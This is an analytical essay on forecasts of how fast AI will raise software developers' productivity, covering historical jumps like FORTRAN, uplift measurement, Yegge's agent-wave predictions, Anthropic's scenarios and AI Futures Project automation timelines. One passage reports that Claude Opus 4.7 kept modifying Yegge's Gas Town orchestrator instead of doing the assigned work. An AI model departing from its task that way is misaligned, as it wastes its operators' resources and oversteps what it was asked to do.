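# How fast AI will change software development over the next five to ten years: the forecasts, their reasoning and how to test them

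## Past jumps in programming productivity and how to measure a new one

Software development means deciding what a program should do, designing it, writing its code, testing it and keeping it useful as needs change. Since the early 2020s, AI systems have taken over a growing part of that work, especially writing code. Forecasters disagree about the next five to ten years. Some expect programmers' productivity to multiply several times over in a quick series of steps. Others expect steady exponential growth until machines do all the coding, and still others expect one large change followed by slower gains.

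Much of this argument relies on history, because new tools have changed programming before. A *productivity jump* is a rise by a large factor in what a programmer or team can produce, caused by a new kind of tool. Two early jumps are the usual basis for comparison, but the figures for them are less certain than they look.

### From machine code to high-level languages

A processor executes only machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for operations such as "add" and for the memory addresses to act on. The first programmers of stored-program computers, in the late 1940s, wrote those numbers themselves, and a small change could force them to recalculate addresses throughout the program. Assembly language automated this clerical work by letting programmers write short names for operations and memory locations, which a program called an assembler turns into machine code. In *Kathleen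 Booth*, the Centre for Computing History credits Booth, a British computer scientist, with creating the first assembly language after she visited the United States in 1947. By 1949 David Wheeler had given the EDSAC computer at Cambridge a start-up routine that accepted letters for operations and decimal numbers for addresses.

The tenfold gain usually quoted for assembly is a guess. In *Blue. No! Yellow!*, an imagined interview with himself, the programmer and author Robert C. Martin (2016) starts from a factor of two for a tiny program. He then argues that the saving grows with program size, since a one-line change that took 20 minutes in assembly could take hours by hand. He settles on ten as an average and says his figures are guesswork.

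High-level languages came next. They let the programmer write something close to ordinary mathematics, and a compiler translates each statement into several machine instructions. Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978) that before 1954 almost everyone programmed in machine or assembly language, and that programming and debugging accounted for up to three quarters of the cost of operating a computer. Earlier systems for automating programming had slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, so most programmers doubted that a compiler could match the speed of their own code.

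John Backus's team at IBM began work on FORTRAN in 1954 and released it to every site with an IBM 704 computer in April 1957. Its programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones, and most sceptics were soon persuaded. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports a survey of 26 sites a year after the release, in which more than half already used FORTRAN for most of their problems.

### Checking the factor of five

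The number most often quoted for this second jump comes from Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had earlier managed software projects at IBM. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, wrote that most observers credit high-level languages with "at least a factor of five in productivity". He gave no source. (The figure was a step in his argument that no single later invention would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.)

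A factor of five appeared much earlier, as a target. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) expected their system to cut coding and debugging to less than one-fifth of the former effort. Their one supporting case was a programmer who took a one-day course, wrote a job in four hours with 47 FORTRAN statements, then corrected an error and had a working program. He thought coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. At eight hours a day, that is a factor of six on the coding alone. The team warned that one case history, picked by the makers of the system, is seldom a good measure. This one does look favourable, because its 47 statements produced about 1,000 machine instructions, or roughly 21 each, whereas a year later Backus put the average at 7, not counting library routines.

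The best early measurement comes from the accounting records of the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract-programming subsidiary of IBM. Most sites could not give Backus accurate programming costs, but this company had logged programmer time and debugging machine time for many jobs in both FORTRAN and assembly. Its cost per debugged machine instruction with FORTRAN was about a quarter of the cost with assembly. The two methods gave machine programs of about the same length for the same job, so the cost per job differed by roughly the same ratio. However, nobody assigned the jobs at random, and managers may well have chosen FORTRAN for the work that suited it.

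Other evidence is thin. In the *Notes and References* to *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects, Brooks cites a 3-to-1 improvement from Nelson (1966), *Management Handbook for the Estimation of Computer Programming Costs*, and adds that the standard deviations are wide. In the book's chapter *Calling the Shot*, he remarked that little data seemed to exist on the use of high-level languages for system programming. In *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, Harrison and Adrangi (1986) compared 279 US defence projects and found that COBOL, FORTRAN and PL/1 each took less effort than assembly for a project of a given size. They also noted that little earlier work had tried to quantify the effect.

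Productivity gains are hard to measure partly because counting lines of code makes a better language look worse. *Cross-language productivity comparisons* gives the example of a system that takes 5,000 lines in assembly or 1,500 in the later language C. Design and testing take time in either language, so the C programmer finishes sooner but writes fewer lines per month. Brooks's notes mention a report by W. M. Taliaffero that programmers wrote 2,400 statements a year whether they used assembler, Fortran or Cobol. If that holds, the gain from a language is the ratio of program lengths, which is 3.3 in the C example and up to 7 at Backus's average for Fortran.

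A fivefold gain is plausible, but "at least" fivefold is more than the evidence supports, since the two direct measurements found threefold and fourfold gains. Brooks was writing about thirty years of improving languages, though, not only the FORTRAN of 1957. Martin's estimate is much lower: he guesses that Fortran saved about 30% over assembly. He deliberately leaves out time spent waiting for the machine, while the Service Bureau counted machine time as a cost, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, cost records deserve more weight than a recollection made decades later.

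Estimates for later advances are smaller or vaguer. Brooks ranked high-level languages above time-sharing, which let programmers work at a terminal and see results at once instead of waiting for a batch run. He wrote that people perceived gains of "integral factors", meaning at least a doubling, from Unix and Interlisp, which made it easy for programs to use one another's files and output. Martin's guesses for the later languages are 20% for C over Fortran, 7% for C++ over C, and about 5% each for Java, Ruby and Clojure. Multiplied together, all the gains he credits to languages after assembly come to less than 2x.

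### From code completion to teams of agents

AI tools for programmers have changed form several times in about five years. The first were code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, which from 2021 suggested the next line or function as the programmer typed, for the programmer to accept or reject. Chat assistants spread after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. With these, the programmer describes a function in plain English or pastes in an error message, then copies the answer into the program. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly puts "chat-oriented programming" in the same series of changes as compilers, operating systems and the web. He argues that each of those made old skills obsolete but left more programmers at work than before.

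A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes code over many steps with little human input. It plans the work, reads the existing files, edits them, runs the tests and corrects its code until the tests pass or it gives up. The software engineer Ian Cooper writes in *These are the days of miracle and wonder* that agents began to succeed at most key coding tasks with the models released in December 2025. In a team of agents, one typically divides up a job, several work on the parts in parallel, and others review the results. At the end of 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The human sets the goal, answers questions and decides whether to accept the result.

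### Four things that uplift can refer to

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies what a person or team achieves, so 1x means no effect and 2x means twice as much. A claim of "3x" means little unless the reader knows which quantity tripled.

The part of the work that AI speeds up may be the typing of code. Cooper revives a division of labour from the days of punched cards, when an analyst found out what the customer needed, a designer planned the system, a programmer worked out the algorithms and data structures, and a coder turned the finished specification into code. Of these four jobs, agents have taken over the coder's most completely. The productivity gain on coding alone is called *coding uplift*, and it can be very large even when the rest of the work goes no faster.

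Finishing a task is a broader measure because it includes understanding the request, testing the code and fixing it. A person's total output is broader still, because a working week also includes meetings, reviewing colleagues' work and deciding what to build. The broadest measure is a company's finished software that reaches users and keeps working.

FORTRAN shows that estimates of the gain from a single tool can differ widely depending on what is measured. Backus reported that the elapsed time for programming often fell to a tenth, while the cost of programming and debugging fell to a quarter. He also wrote that in assembly this work usually made up between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If the other costs stayed the same, cutting programming and debugging costs to a quarter of their former level would make solving the whole problem only 1.6 to 2.3 times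 cheaper.

The measured gain also depends on the period studied. Cooper recalls that in the 1990s, business departments used visual tools such as PowerBuilder and Microsoft Access to build their own applications without waiting for the IT department. When the people who had built them left, or needs outgrew what the tools could do, IT staff often had to rewrite the applications in conventional languages, and the total cost was higher than if IT had written them from the start. A study that timed only the first version would have recorded a large productivity gain, even though there was none over the life of the software.

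### Speed uplift and value uplift

*Speed uplift* is how much faster people do a given set of tasks with AI. *Value uplift* is how much more valuable a person's whole output is with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project.

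In an invented example, the researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 32 hours, and the researcher spends the other 8 building a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Nobody much needed the dashboard, so it is worth only about as much to the project as 12 hours of the old analysis.

- On the tasks the researcher would have done anyway, speed uplift is 40/32, or 1.25x.
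- On the tasks actually done, speed uplift is (40 + 80)/40, or 3x.
- Value uplift is (40 + 12)/40, or 1.3x.

Speed figures can overstate a tool's value even when people report their time accurately. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in eight hours that would have taken eighty without it, and the dashboard is worth twelve hours of work. Building it makes sense at eight hours but not at eighty, which is why the researcher never built it before. When a tool makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, and a count of hours saved values each one at the time it would have taken without the tool. METR expects speed figures to overstate value for this reason, and when it surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. Speed figures can also understate value, because they miss valuable work that people could not have done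 without AI.

Most forecasts are ultimately about value, but value is harder to ask about. METR tried several wordings. For example, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The two answers could differ even if respondents knew their own productivity perfectly, because several copies of one person would have to coordinate and the last copy might add less than the first.

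### The arithmetic of compression

*Compression* is the arrival within a few years of several productivity jumps that would earlier have been spread over decades. If k jumps each multiply productivity by a factor f, the total gain is f^k. To compare this with steady growth, take the *doubling time*, d, which is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Over T years steady growth multiplies productivity by 2^(T/d). Setting that equal to f^k and solving for d gives

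d = T ln 2 / (k ln f).

Five jumps of 5x multiply to 3,125x. Spread over fifty years, they amount to a doubling every 4.3 years, or growth of about 17% a year. Squeezed into five years, the same jumps mean a doubling about every five months. The result depends heavily on the size of each jump:

| Jumps | Period | Total gain | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 5x | 50 years | 3,125x | 4.3 years | 17% |
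| Five of 5x | 5 years | 3,125x | 5 months | 400% |
| Five of 2x | 5 years | 32x | 1 year | 100% |
| Five of 1.3x | 5 years | 3.7x | 2.6 years | 30% |
| One of 5x | 5 years | 5x | 2.2 years | 38% |

On a generous reading, past productivity growth roughly matched the first row. Martin's 10x for assembly and Brooks's 5x for languages, with an assumed 2x each for time-sharing and programming environments, multiply to 200x between 1949 and 1986, or about 15% a year. Martin's own guesses for the whole sequence from binary code to Clojure multiply to only about 19x by 2016, or 4.5% a year. A forecast of "fifty years of progress in five" therefore means a factor of about 1,000 at the first rate but only about 9 at the second.

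The formula also works only if the jumps multiply, which requires every f to refer to the same thing. A 5x gain in typing code followed by a 5x gain in testing it does not make a 25x gain in finished software. A doubling time is also an average over steps, so with one 5x jump a year, a six-month study could show a fivefold rise or no change, depending on when it began.

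## The forecast that productivity will multiply again with each new kind of tool

The most explicit forecast of repeated productivity jumps is *Revenge of the junior developer* (Yegge, March 2025), which divided programming into six overlapping waves. It put traditional coding in 2022, code completion in 2023, chat in 2024 and coding agents in the first half of 2025. "Agent clusters", in which one developer runs many agents in parallel, would follow in the second half of that year. In 2026, "agent fleets" would let a developer run a hundred or more agents with the help of other agents that supervise them.

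He wrote that each wave from chat onwards is "conservatively about 5x as productive as the previous wave". He thought a wave would reach 10x given time to mature, but expected the next one to overtake it first. He offered no measurements for either number.

Steve Yegge is a programmer who spent about 20 years at Amazon and Google. When he wrote the essay, he worked for Sourcegraph, which sold AI coding tools, and he credited most of the ideas to his boss there. The programmer Simon Willison had called him "hardly an unbiased source" when discussing an earlier essay, but added that Yegge's anecdotes matched his own experience.

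### 625x or 5x

Four waves that each multiply productivity by 5 would multiply it by 625. Between 2023, the year before the chat wave, and 2026, productivity would therefore double about every four months.

In a passage on budgets, however, Yegge expected only about 5x per developer by the last quarter of 2025. He got there by counting agents. One agent, if somebody keeps it busy all day, is worth about one extra junior developer. A developer who looks after two agents doubles their output, and one who runs five gets about 5x. The two ways of reckoning drift apart quickly:

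| Wave | Yegge's date | Multiplying 5x per wave | Counting agents as junior developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2024 | 5x | no figure |
| Coding agents | First half of 2025 | 25x | 2x, with two agents |
| Agent clusters | Second half of 2025 | 125x | 5x, with five agents |
| Agent fleets | 2026 | 625x | about 100x, with a hundred agents |

Yegge gave no figure for fleets, so the 100x is an extension of his rule of thumb. The multiplied figures start from coding by hand, and the counted ones from whatever the developer produced in early 2025. But even for a developer who already used chat, multiplying gives 25x for clusters, while counting gives 5x. Yegge allowed for a slow start in 2025, which may explain part of the gap.

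### Why each tool should bring another jump

Yegge expects productivity to multiply again because each new kind of tool does a longer stretch of the work without a human. With code completion the programmer judges every line, and with chat they copy code and error messages back and forth, but an agent handles those steps itself. In Yegge's example, the developer types the number of a bug report and asks for a fix, and the agent does most of the rest. He estimated that agents remove the human as the bottleneck for 90% to 99% of the work.

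Someone still has to notice when an agent has finished, got stuck or gone astray, and one person can do that for only a few agents. In the 2025 conference talk *Beyond the IDE*, Yegge said he could manage about four on separate projects, or 15 to 20 on a single project, before switching between them overwhelmed him. Much of what he typed was routine instructions to review the code, fix what the review found and test again. A supervising agent could give those instructions and call the human only for problems it could not settle, which is the step from clusters to fleets.

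It is less clear how far these steps depend on better models. In *2026* (2025), a talk with Gene Kim, his co-author on a book about AI coding, Yegge argued that even if models had stopped improving, putting them to full use was "strictly an engineering problem". A few weeks later, in *The Future of Coding Agents* (2026), he wrote that his system for running many agents had been a struggle until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made it smooth overnight. He expects models to keep improving. When Gergely Orosz asked him why in *Steve Yegge on AI Agents and the Future of Software Engineering* (2026), he answered that Anthropic's releases now came about two months apart instead of four, and that the mistakes people complain about become training material for the next model.

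### Whether the factors multiply

Yegge defined each factor relative to the wave before, so in theory they multiply. Even if one agent does five times the work of a developer using chat, five agents will do 25 times as much only when the work splits into independent parts, the developer can direct all five without delay, and their changes fit together afterwards. Yegge has described how one agent may change the event system underneath a web portal so much that the agent building the portal has to start again. He expected merging to replace coding as the bottleneck.

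Clusters and fleets also raise productivity in a different way than a compiler does. FORTRAN made each instruction cheaper to produce. A cluster mostly adds workers, and its cost rises with their number. At Yegge's rate of $10 an hour, one agent costs $80 for an eight-hour day and a hundred cost $8,000. That may still be cheaper than hiring people, but adding agents raises output per developer without raising output per dollar spent on agents.

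Each new tool raises productivity by less when part of the work still takes as long as before. Alderson, in *Has the cost of software just dropped 90 percent*, reports that a month's project now takes a week, but the thinking takes about as long as it did. If thinking fills three days of that five-day week, making the implementation another five times faster shortens the project to 3.4 days, a gain of only about 1.5x. O'Bryant (2026), in *2x, not 10x*, expects better models to add less and less for a different reason. He thinks agents took off when they became reliable enough to work towards a goal and check their own results, which brought maybe a 2x gain. He compares further improvement to being tall enough to climb several stairs at a time, which matters much less than being able to climb one.

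There is little direct evidence on the size of each step. Yegge later estimated that completion raised productivity by 30% and that chat multiplied it by 3 to 5 for people who used it well, which is close to his original figure but rests on his own experience. For the gain from chat to agents, he relies on Andrew Glover of OpenAI, who told him and Kim that some engineers who used Codex, the company's coding agent, were ten times as productive as colleagues of the same rank who did not.

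That is twice the factor Yegge forecast, but the comparison between the engineers mixes differences between tools with differences between projects. The engineers had chosen their own tools, and those who worked on ChatGPT's huge, tangled codebase had held back from using agents because agents struggled there. Reviewers also rejected more of the agents' code. Yegge and Kim reported only a double-digit percentage gain from an effort to raise productivity among 3,000 developers at Booking.com. That is far below 5x, though Kim thought the figure incomplete.

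### How the dated predictions turned out

Yegge called his forecast "spot on" in the 2025 talk, and said in *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (2026), a talk the following spring, that everything had happened exactly on his schedule. His own reports support his forecast of roughly when the tools would become possible, but not of how many developers would use them.

Yegge forecast that clusters of agents would arrive by the third quarter of 2025. That August he was running five to ten agents and began to write an orchestrator, a program that assigns work to agents and keeps them running. About three weeks later he asked a conference audience who else ran 12 agents at once, and one person raised a hand. He guessed that only 1% to 2% of the world's developers used agents. So clusters arrived on time for a few enthusiasts, but he had told companies that "each of your developers" would have one.

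Yegge had forecast fleets of agents by early 2026 at the latest. On 1 January 2026, he released his fourth orchestrator in five months, described in *Welcome to Gas Town* (2026). The developer talks mostly to one agent, the "Mayor", which starts jobs for temporary worker agents. Another agent watches for workers that get stuck, and another merges the workers' changes one at a time. The design is very close to the one he had forecast, but the system ran 20 to 30 agents instead of a hundred, and he warned nearly everyone not to use it. Workers fixed some bugs two or three times and lost other fixes.

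In the spring after Gas Town's release, Yegge said that people at large companies had found good uses for it, but that nobody had yet built the control software a business would need to run many such teams. By May, according to his note on *Welcome to Gas City* (2026), he had moved all his own work to a successor. In August he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself. It stopped working properly with Claude Opus 4.7, which kept modifying the system instead of doing real work. This failure with a newer model casts doubt on the idea that gains from models and gains from orchestration simply multiply.

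The best support for the fleet prediction is Jarred Sumner's move of Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from the programming language Zig to Rust, described in *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026). Agents working in parallel under Sumner alone made 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes) in 11 days, using about $165,000 worth of AI processing at list prices. That is about $15,000 a day, in line with Yegge's "thousands of dollars a day" for fleets. The new code was in place by mid-May 2026, a few months later than Yegge predicted but within the extra six months he had said his dates might need. However, translating a program suits agents unusually well because the old version already defines what the new one must do.

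The prediction about productivity failed. If 1% to 2% of developers used agents in autumn 2025, the typical developer cannot have gained 5x from them by the end of the year. The prediction still fails if it is given the extra six months. The median speed uplift in METR's early-2026 survey was well short of 5x. Even at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had access to an unreleased one, the median answer among 130 research staff in March was about 4x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

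Yegge was right about how much heavy users of AI would spend, but he overestimated how many companies would spend that much. He told companies to find an extra $50,000 per developer by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he described a startup founder who was spending about $60,000 a year on AI, but the founder was one of the heaviest users he knew. That spring, companies usually told him they had just given everyone Copilot.

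Yegge bases his adoption figures on conversations, and people have disputed them. In April 2026 he estimated that 20% of the industry were heavy users of agents, 20% were refusers and 60% still used chat-style tools, and he said Google was no different. As Willison records, Addy Osmani of Google replied that more than 40,000 of its engineers used agentic coding every week. Another of Yegge's predictions can soon be checked: in late 2025 he said that within 12 to 18 months machines would write all code and engineers would no longer look at it.

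### Claims of a hundredfold gain

By 2026 Yegge was describing gains much larger than 5x. He told Orosz that someone working with AI at full speed might manage only three productive hours a day but would still be a hundred times as productive as without it. In *Steve's Press*, Yegge reproduces a more cautious version from the March 2026 New York Times Magazine: "10 to 20 — to even 100 — times as productive as I've ever been".

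His own output allows a rough check of the forecast. He estimates that he wrote about 1.1 million lines of released code by hand in 40 years, and close to a million with AI in 2025, which is about 36 times his average yearly rate by hand. The comparison favors AI, because the 2025 total appears to include orchestrators that he threw away.

*100x Developers* (Carreras, 2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would mean doing 300 working days' work in three days. Carreras can imagine it for a complete beginner who builds a website, or for someone who counts the time a small tool saves all their colleagues. It could also happen on very small tasks, but Carreras's example, ten minutes instead of almost three hours, is only about an 18-fold gain.

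Orosz asked why the world isn't seeing more and better software. Yegge answered that large companies cannot absorb what their fastest engineers produce, and that the new products will come from small ones. He expects at least a year in which small firms outperform large ones by more than ever before. This prediction is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

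### Forecasts of upheaval without a multiple

Other practitioners expect as much change as Yegge but don't say how many jumps there will be. Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, predicts that the craft of writing code will disappear and that people will stop reviewing code line by line. Thorsten Ball co-founded Amp, which sells a coding agent, and he says some of this has long been true there. He doesn't say how much productivity will multiply or give any dates. Paul Dix, who founded the database company InfluxData, also thinks that code written and reviewed by humans will disappear. But he thinks most companies have too much friction for a developer to ship even twice as much on the main products, "let alone 10x or 100x". The two views are compatible, because machines could write nearly all code while the output of finished software grows far less.

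Laurie Voss, a co-founder of npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code, looks ten years ahead. Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, rests the forecast on two assumptions that he himself calls very big. One is that agents will take over everything that follows the writing of code, because he sees nothing structural to prevent it. He expects this to happen in a particular order:

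- The cost of writing code has already collapsed.
- Reviewing and maintaining code will go soon.
- Releasing software and scaling it up to more users come next.
- Deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good and making software pleasant to use may stay with people.

He also assumes that demand for software has no practical upper limit, since dentists, schools and small businesses use bad software only because they can't afford better. This assumption affects the number of developer jobs more than the output of each developer.

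The order is better supported at the top of the list. Voss points out that models went from fixing about half of the real bugs in a standard test to about 95% in two years. He has not yet seen anyone try agents on scaling up, so he is extrapolating from other tasks there.

Voss does not say how much productivity will multiply, and his forecast implies a large gain only if the parts of the work left to people are small. If those parts take up a fifth of the work today, automating everything else would raise productivity at most fivefold over the decade. Voss does not seem to expect a sudden break. In an interview with Bronsdon (2026) on *AI Codes*, he compared AI with the web in 1997, and according to the episode notes, he thinks diminishing returns could reduce the profits of the leading model makers. Voss works for Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so his employer has a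 commercial interest in "deciding what counts as good".

### Anthropic's scenario of 100 people doing the work of 10,000

The largest multiples come from Anthropic, which sketches three possible futures. In the mildest, models stop improving, and a company of 100 people can still increasingly do the work of 1,000 as today's tools spread. In the next, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading for this one. (In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the company offers no figure.)

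The middle scenario therefore means 100x to 1,000x per person, a range that includes Yegge's 625x. It is a bolder claim than his because it covers all of a company's work, not only its software. The reasoning is that gains compound as AI speeds up the work of building better AI, which then speeds up that work further, while each employee directs a growing hierarchy of agents.

Anthropic gives no date, but we can estimate a rough one from its figures. Code merged per engineer was flat until 2025 and reached eight times its 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026, which is three doublings in about 16 months. If output per person started at the 4x that staff estimated in March 2026 and grew at that pace, it would reach 100x in spring 2028 and 1,000x in late 2029. These dates are probably too early. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and its engineers already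 produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

Anthropic's most striking single case has a similar weakness. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Doing four years' work within a month is a speedup of about 48x. But Anthropic lists the fixes among jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so they must have been worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

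## The forecast that gains will grow exponentially until coding is fully automated

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, calculates its dates from a few stated inputs, whereas Yegge dated his waves from experience and Anthropic left its scenarios undated. Anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how far the date moves. The group also expects fairly smooth growth instead of separate jumps. It forecasts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group published its current method in August 2026 and in November moved its dates much earlier.

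### From three numbers to a date

Since 1x means no effect, the gain from AI is the coding uplift minus 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this gain grows exponentially, and ask when it will reach the level of an Automated Coder. If U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time of the gain, the wait is

t = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

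Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, estimates that coding uplift is 2x today, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20x when coding is fully automated. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November.

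At this rate the gain grows about fivefold a year, much like one of Yegge's jumps annually. However, it covers only coding, and it starts from 2x at a time when Yegge's multiplication had already reached 625x.

Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at the milestone | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |
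| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.4x | 5 months | 20x | 28 months | December 2028 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.4x | 8 months | 20x | 45 months | May 2030 |

The doubling time matters most because the wait is proportional to it, but depends only on the logarithms of the two uplift figures. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest believable figure for today's uplift. Even that would delay the milestone by only about two years if the doubling time stayed at five months. But the doubling time might change too, because evidence that AI barely helps programmers today would also cast doubt on how fast that help is growing.

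### Where the three numbers come from

The first estimate of the doubling time came from two polls of Anthropic's staff. The typical answer was a coding uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3. That is a 12-fold increase, or a doubling about every two months.

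The forecasters thought this was too fast to extrapolate. Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks, so they estimated when a model that good would have appeared if the trend had continued. Using that date stretches the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to five months purely on judgement, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both have the impression that growth is slower.

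An obvious objection is that the polls record what employees of an AI company believe about their own speed. The two polls also aren't quite comparable, because the first gives a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second gives a geometric mean. Kokotajlo agrees that the staff probably exaggerate, but says this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. If everyone reports twice the true gain, both 0.25 and 3 are twice too high, and the rise is still twelvefold.

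The reply is correct but incomplete, because exaggeration may well have grown as the tools became more impressive. Suppose the 1.25x was accurate and the true figure for Mythos Preview was 2x, which is Kokotajlo's own estimate for August. Then the gain rose from 25% to 100%, which is only two doublings. With the same correction for the trend, the doubling time becomes a little over six months, and the Automated Coder arrives about half a year later than in his calculation.

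The 2x figure for today is a compromise between the staff's 4x and the 1.04x to 1.2x that METR found in an experiment, which probably missed some of the programmers who benefit most. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x covers all the labour in AI research and development, and Kokotajlo presumes that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

The 20x is harder to justify. The group's full model gives 32x at the milestone, but the group lowered this to 20x because the model does not account for companies' ability to use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. A reader of the AI Futures Project raised the more basic objection that however much AI speeds up a programmer, it may still produce nothing without one. The reply in the discussion was that AI will take over the work gradually until it does all of it, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close full automation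 is.

The reader still had doubts, because a programmer who plans a component and hands it to an agent is doing something different from a manager who just asks for a result. The reader later added that managers might stop needing programmers long before uplift reaches 32x, or might still need them after the best programmers have gone far beyond it. But with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, even a threshold of 100x would delay the forecast date by only a year.

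### Why the gain might grow exponentially

Two polls can't show whether growth is exponential. The case for exponential growth comes mainly from the group's full model, which replaces the fixed doubling time with a chain of causes. The model centres on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the computing power doubles effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. That gives an AI company more coding labour, which speeds up its research and raises effective compute further.

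The share of tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. A simplified calculation shows why such a curve produces exponential gains. Suppose AI does a share f of the coding in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Uplift is then 1/(1 − f), so automating half of the work gives 2x and automating 95% gives 20x. Now let f follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%:

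f = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and therefore 1/(1 − f) = 1 + e^x.

Here x rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute. The gain, uplift minus 1, is exactly e^x, so it grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. The share of work automated rises more slowly as it approaches 100%, but each further percentage point removes a larger part of the remaining human work.

The AI Futures Project sets the ceiling above 100% because its forecasters find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. The gain therefore grows faster as the milestone approaches. With a ceiling of 105%, for example, the simplified formula gives a gain of about 12x where the ordinary curve gives 8x, and AI does all the coding by the time the ordinary curve reaches about 21x.

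The forecasters fit the full model to today's uplift and the present doubling time, then used it to estimate when AI alone could do every coding task. Kokotajlo's median was October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple sum gave. The steeper curve and AI's help with AI research probably explain much of the difference. The full model also accounts for slower growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers, which would make the date later.

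Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a version without the high ceiling in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time. Kwa chose cautious assumptions. In his model, AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the work left for people limits overall speed. His median forecast for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

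Kwa's date is four and a half years after the one from Kokotajlo's simple sum, but the milestones differ. By the simplified formula, 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100x. If uplift doubles every five months, it reaches 100x about a year after it reaches 20x. Kwa also counts research, not only coding. The remaining gap is mostly a disagreement about speed. In both forecasts, coding at a leading AI company is almost completely automated within the next seven years.

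Growth might also slow before then. Brendan Halstead suspects that the limit will be whether companies can rely on an AI's judgement and intentions, rather than its technical skill. If judgement and intentions improve more slowly than skill, a model that writes excellent code might still need a person to supervise it. Eli Lifland thinks a shortage of training data could cause some delay, and he adds more time to his forecast for mistakes nobody has noticed yet. He did the same in 2025, when an earlier forecasting model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone and his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

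### Time horizons and revenue as cross-checks

Before August, the group based its dates on METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. The required horizon isn't a firm basis for a date, because a single model can change a forecaster's estimate of it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

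The other cross-check is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks. The index currently gains about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it achieved an Automated Coder, then extrapolate revenue to that level, allowing for slower growth of five to seven times a year. Revenue is a loose proxy for capability because, as several readers pointed out, wider adoption or generous financing can raise it without better models, and competition could hold it down while models improve.

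Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the same projection then determines when AI companies will have it. One person also chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have favored their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple model's answer before he set his uplift inputs.

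### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

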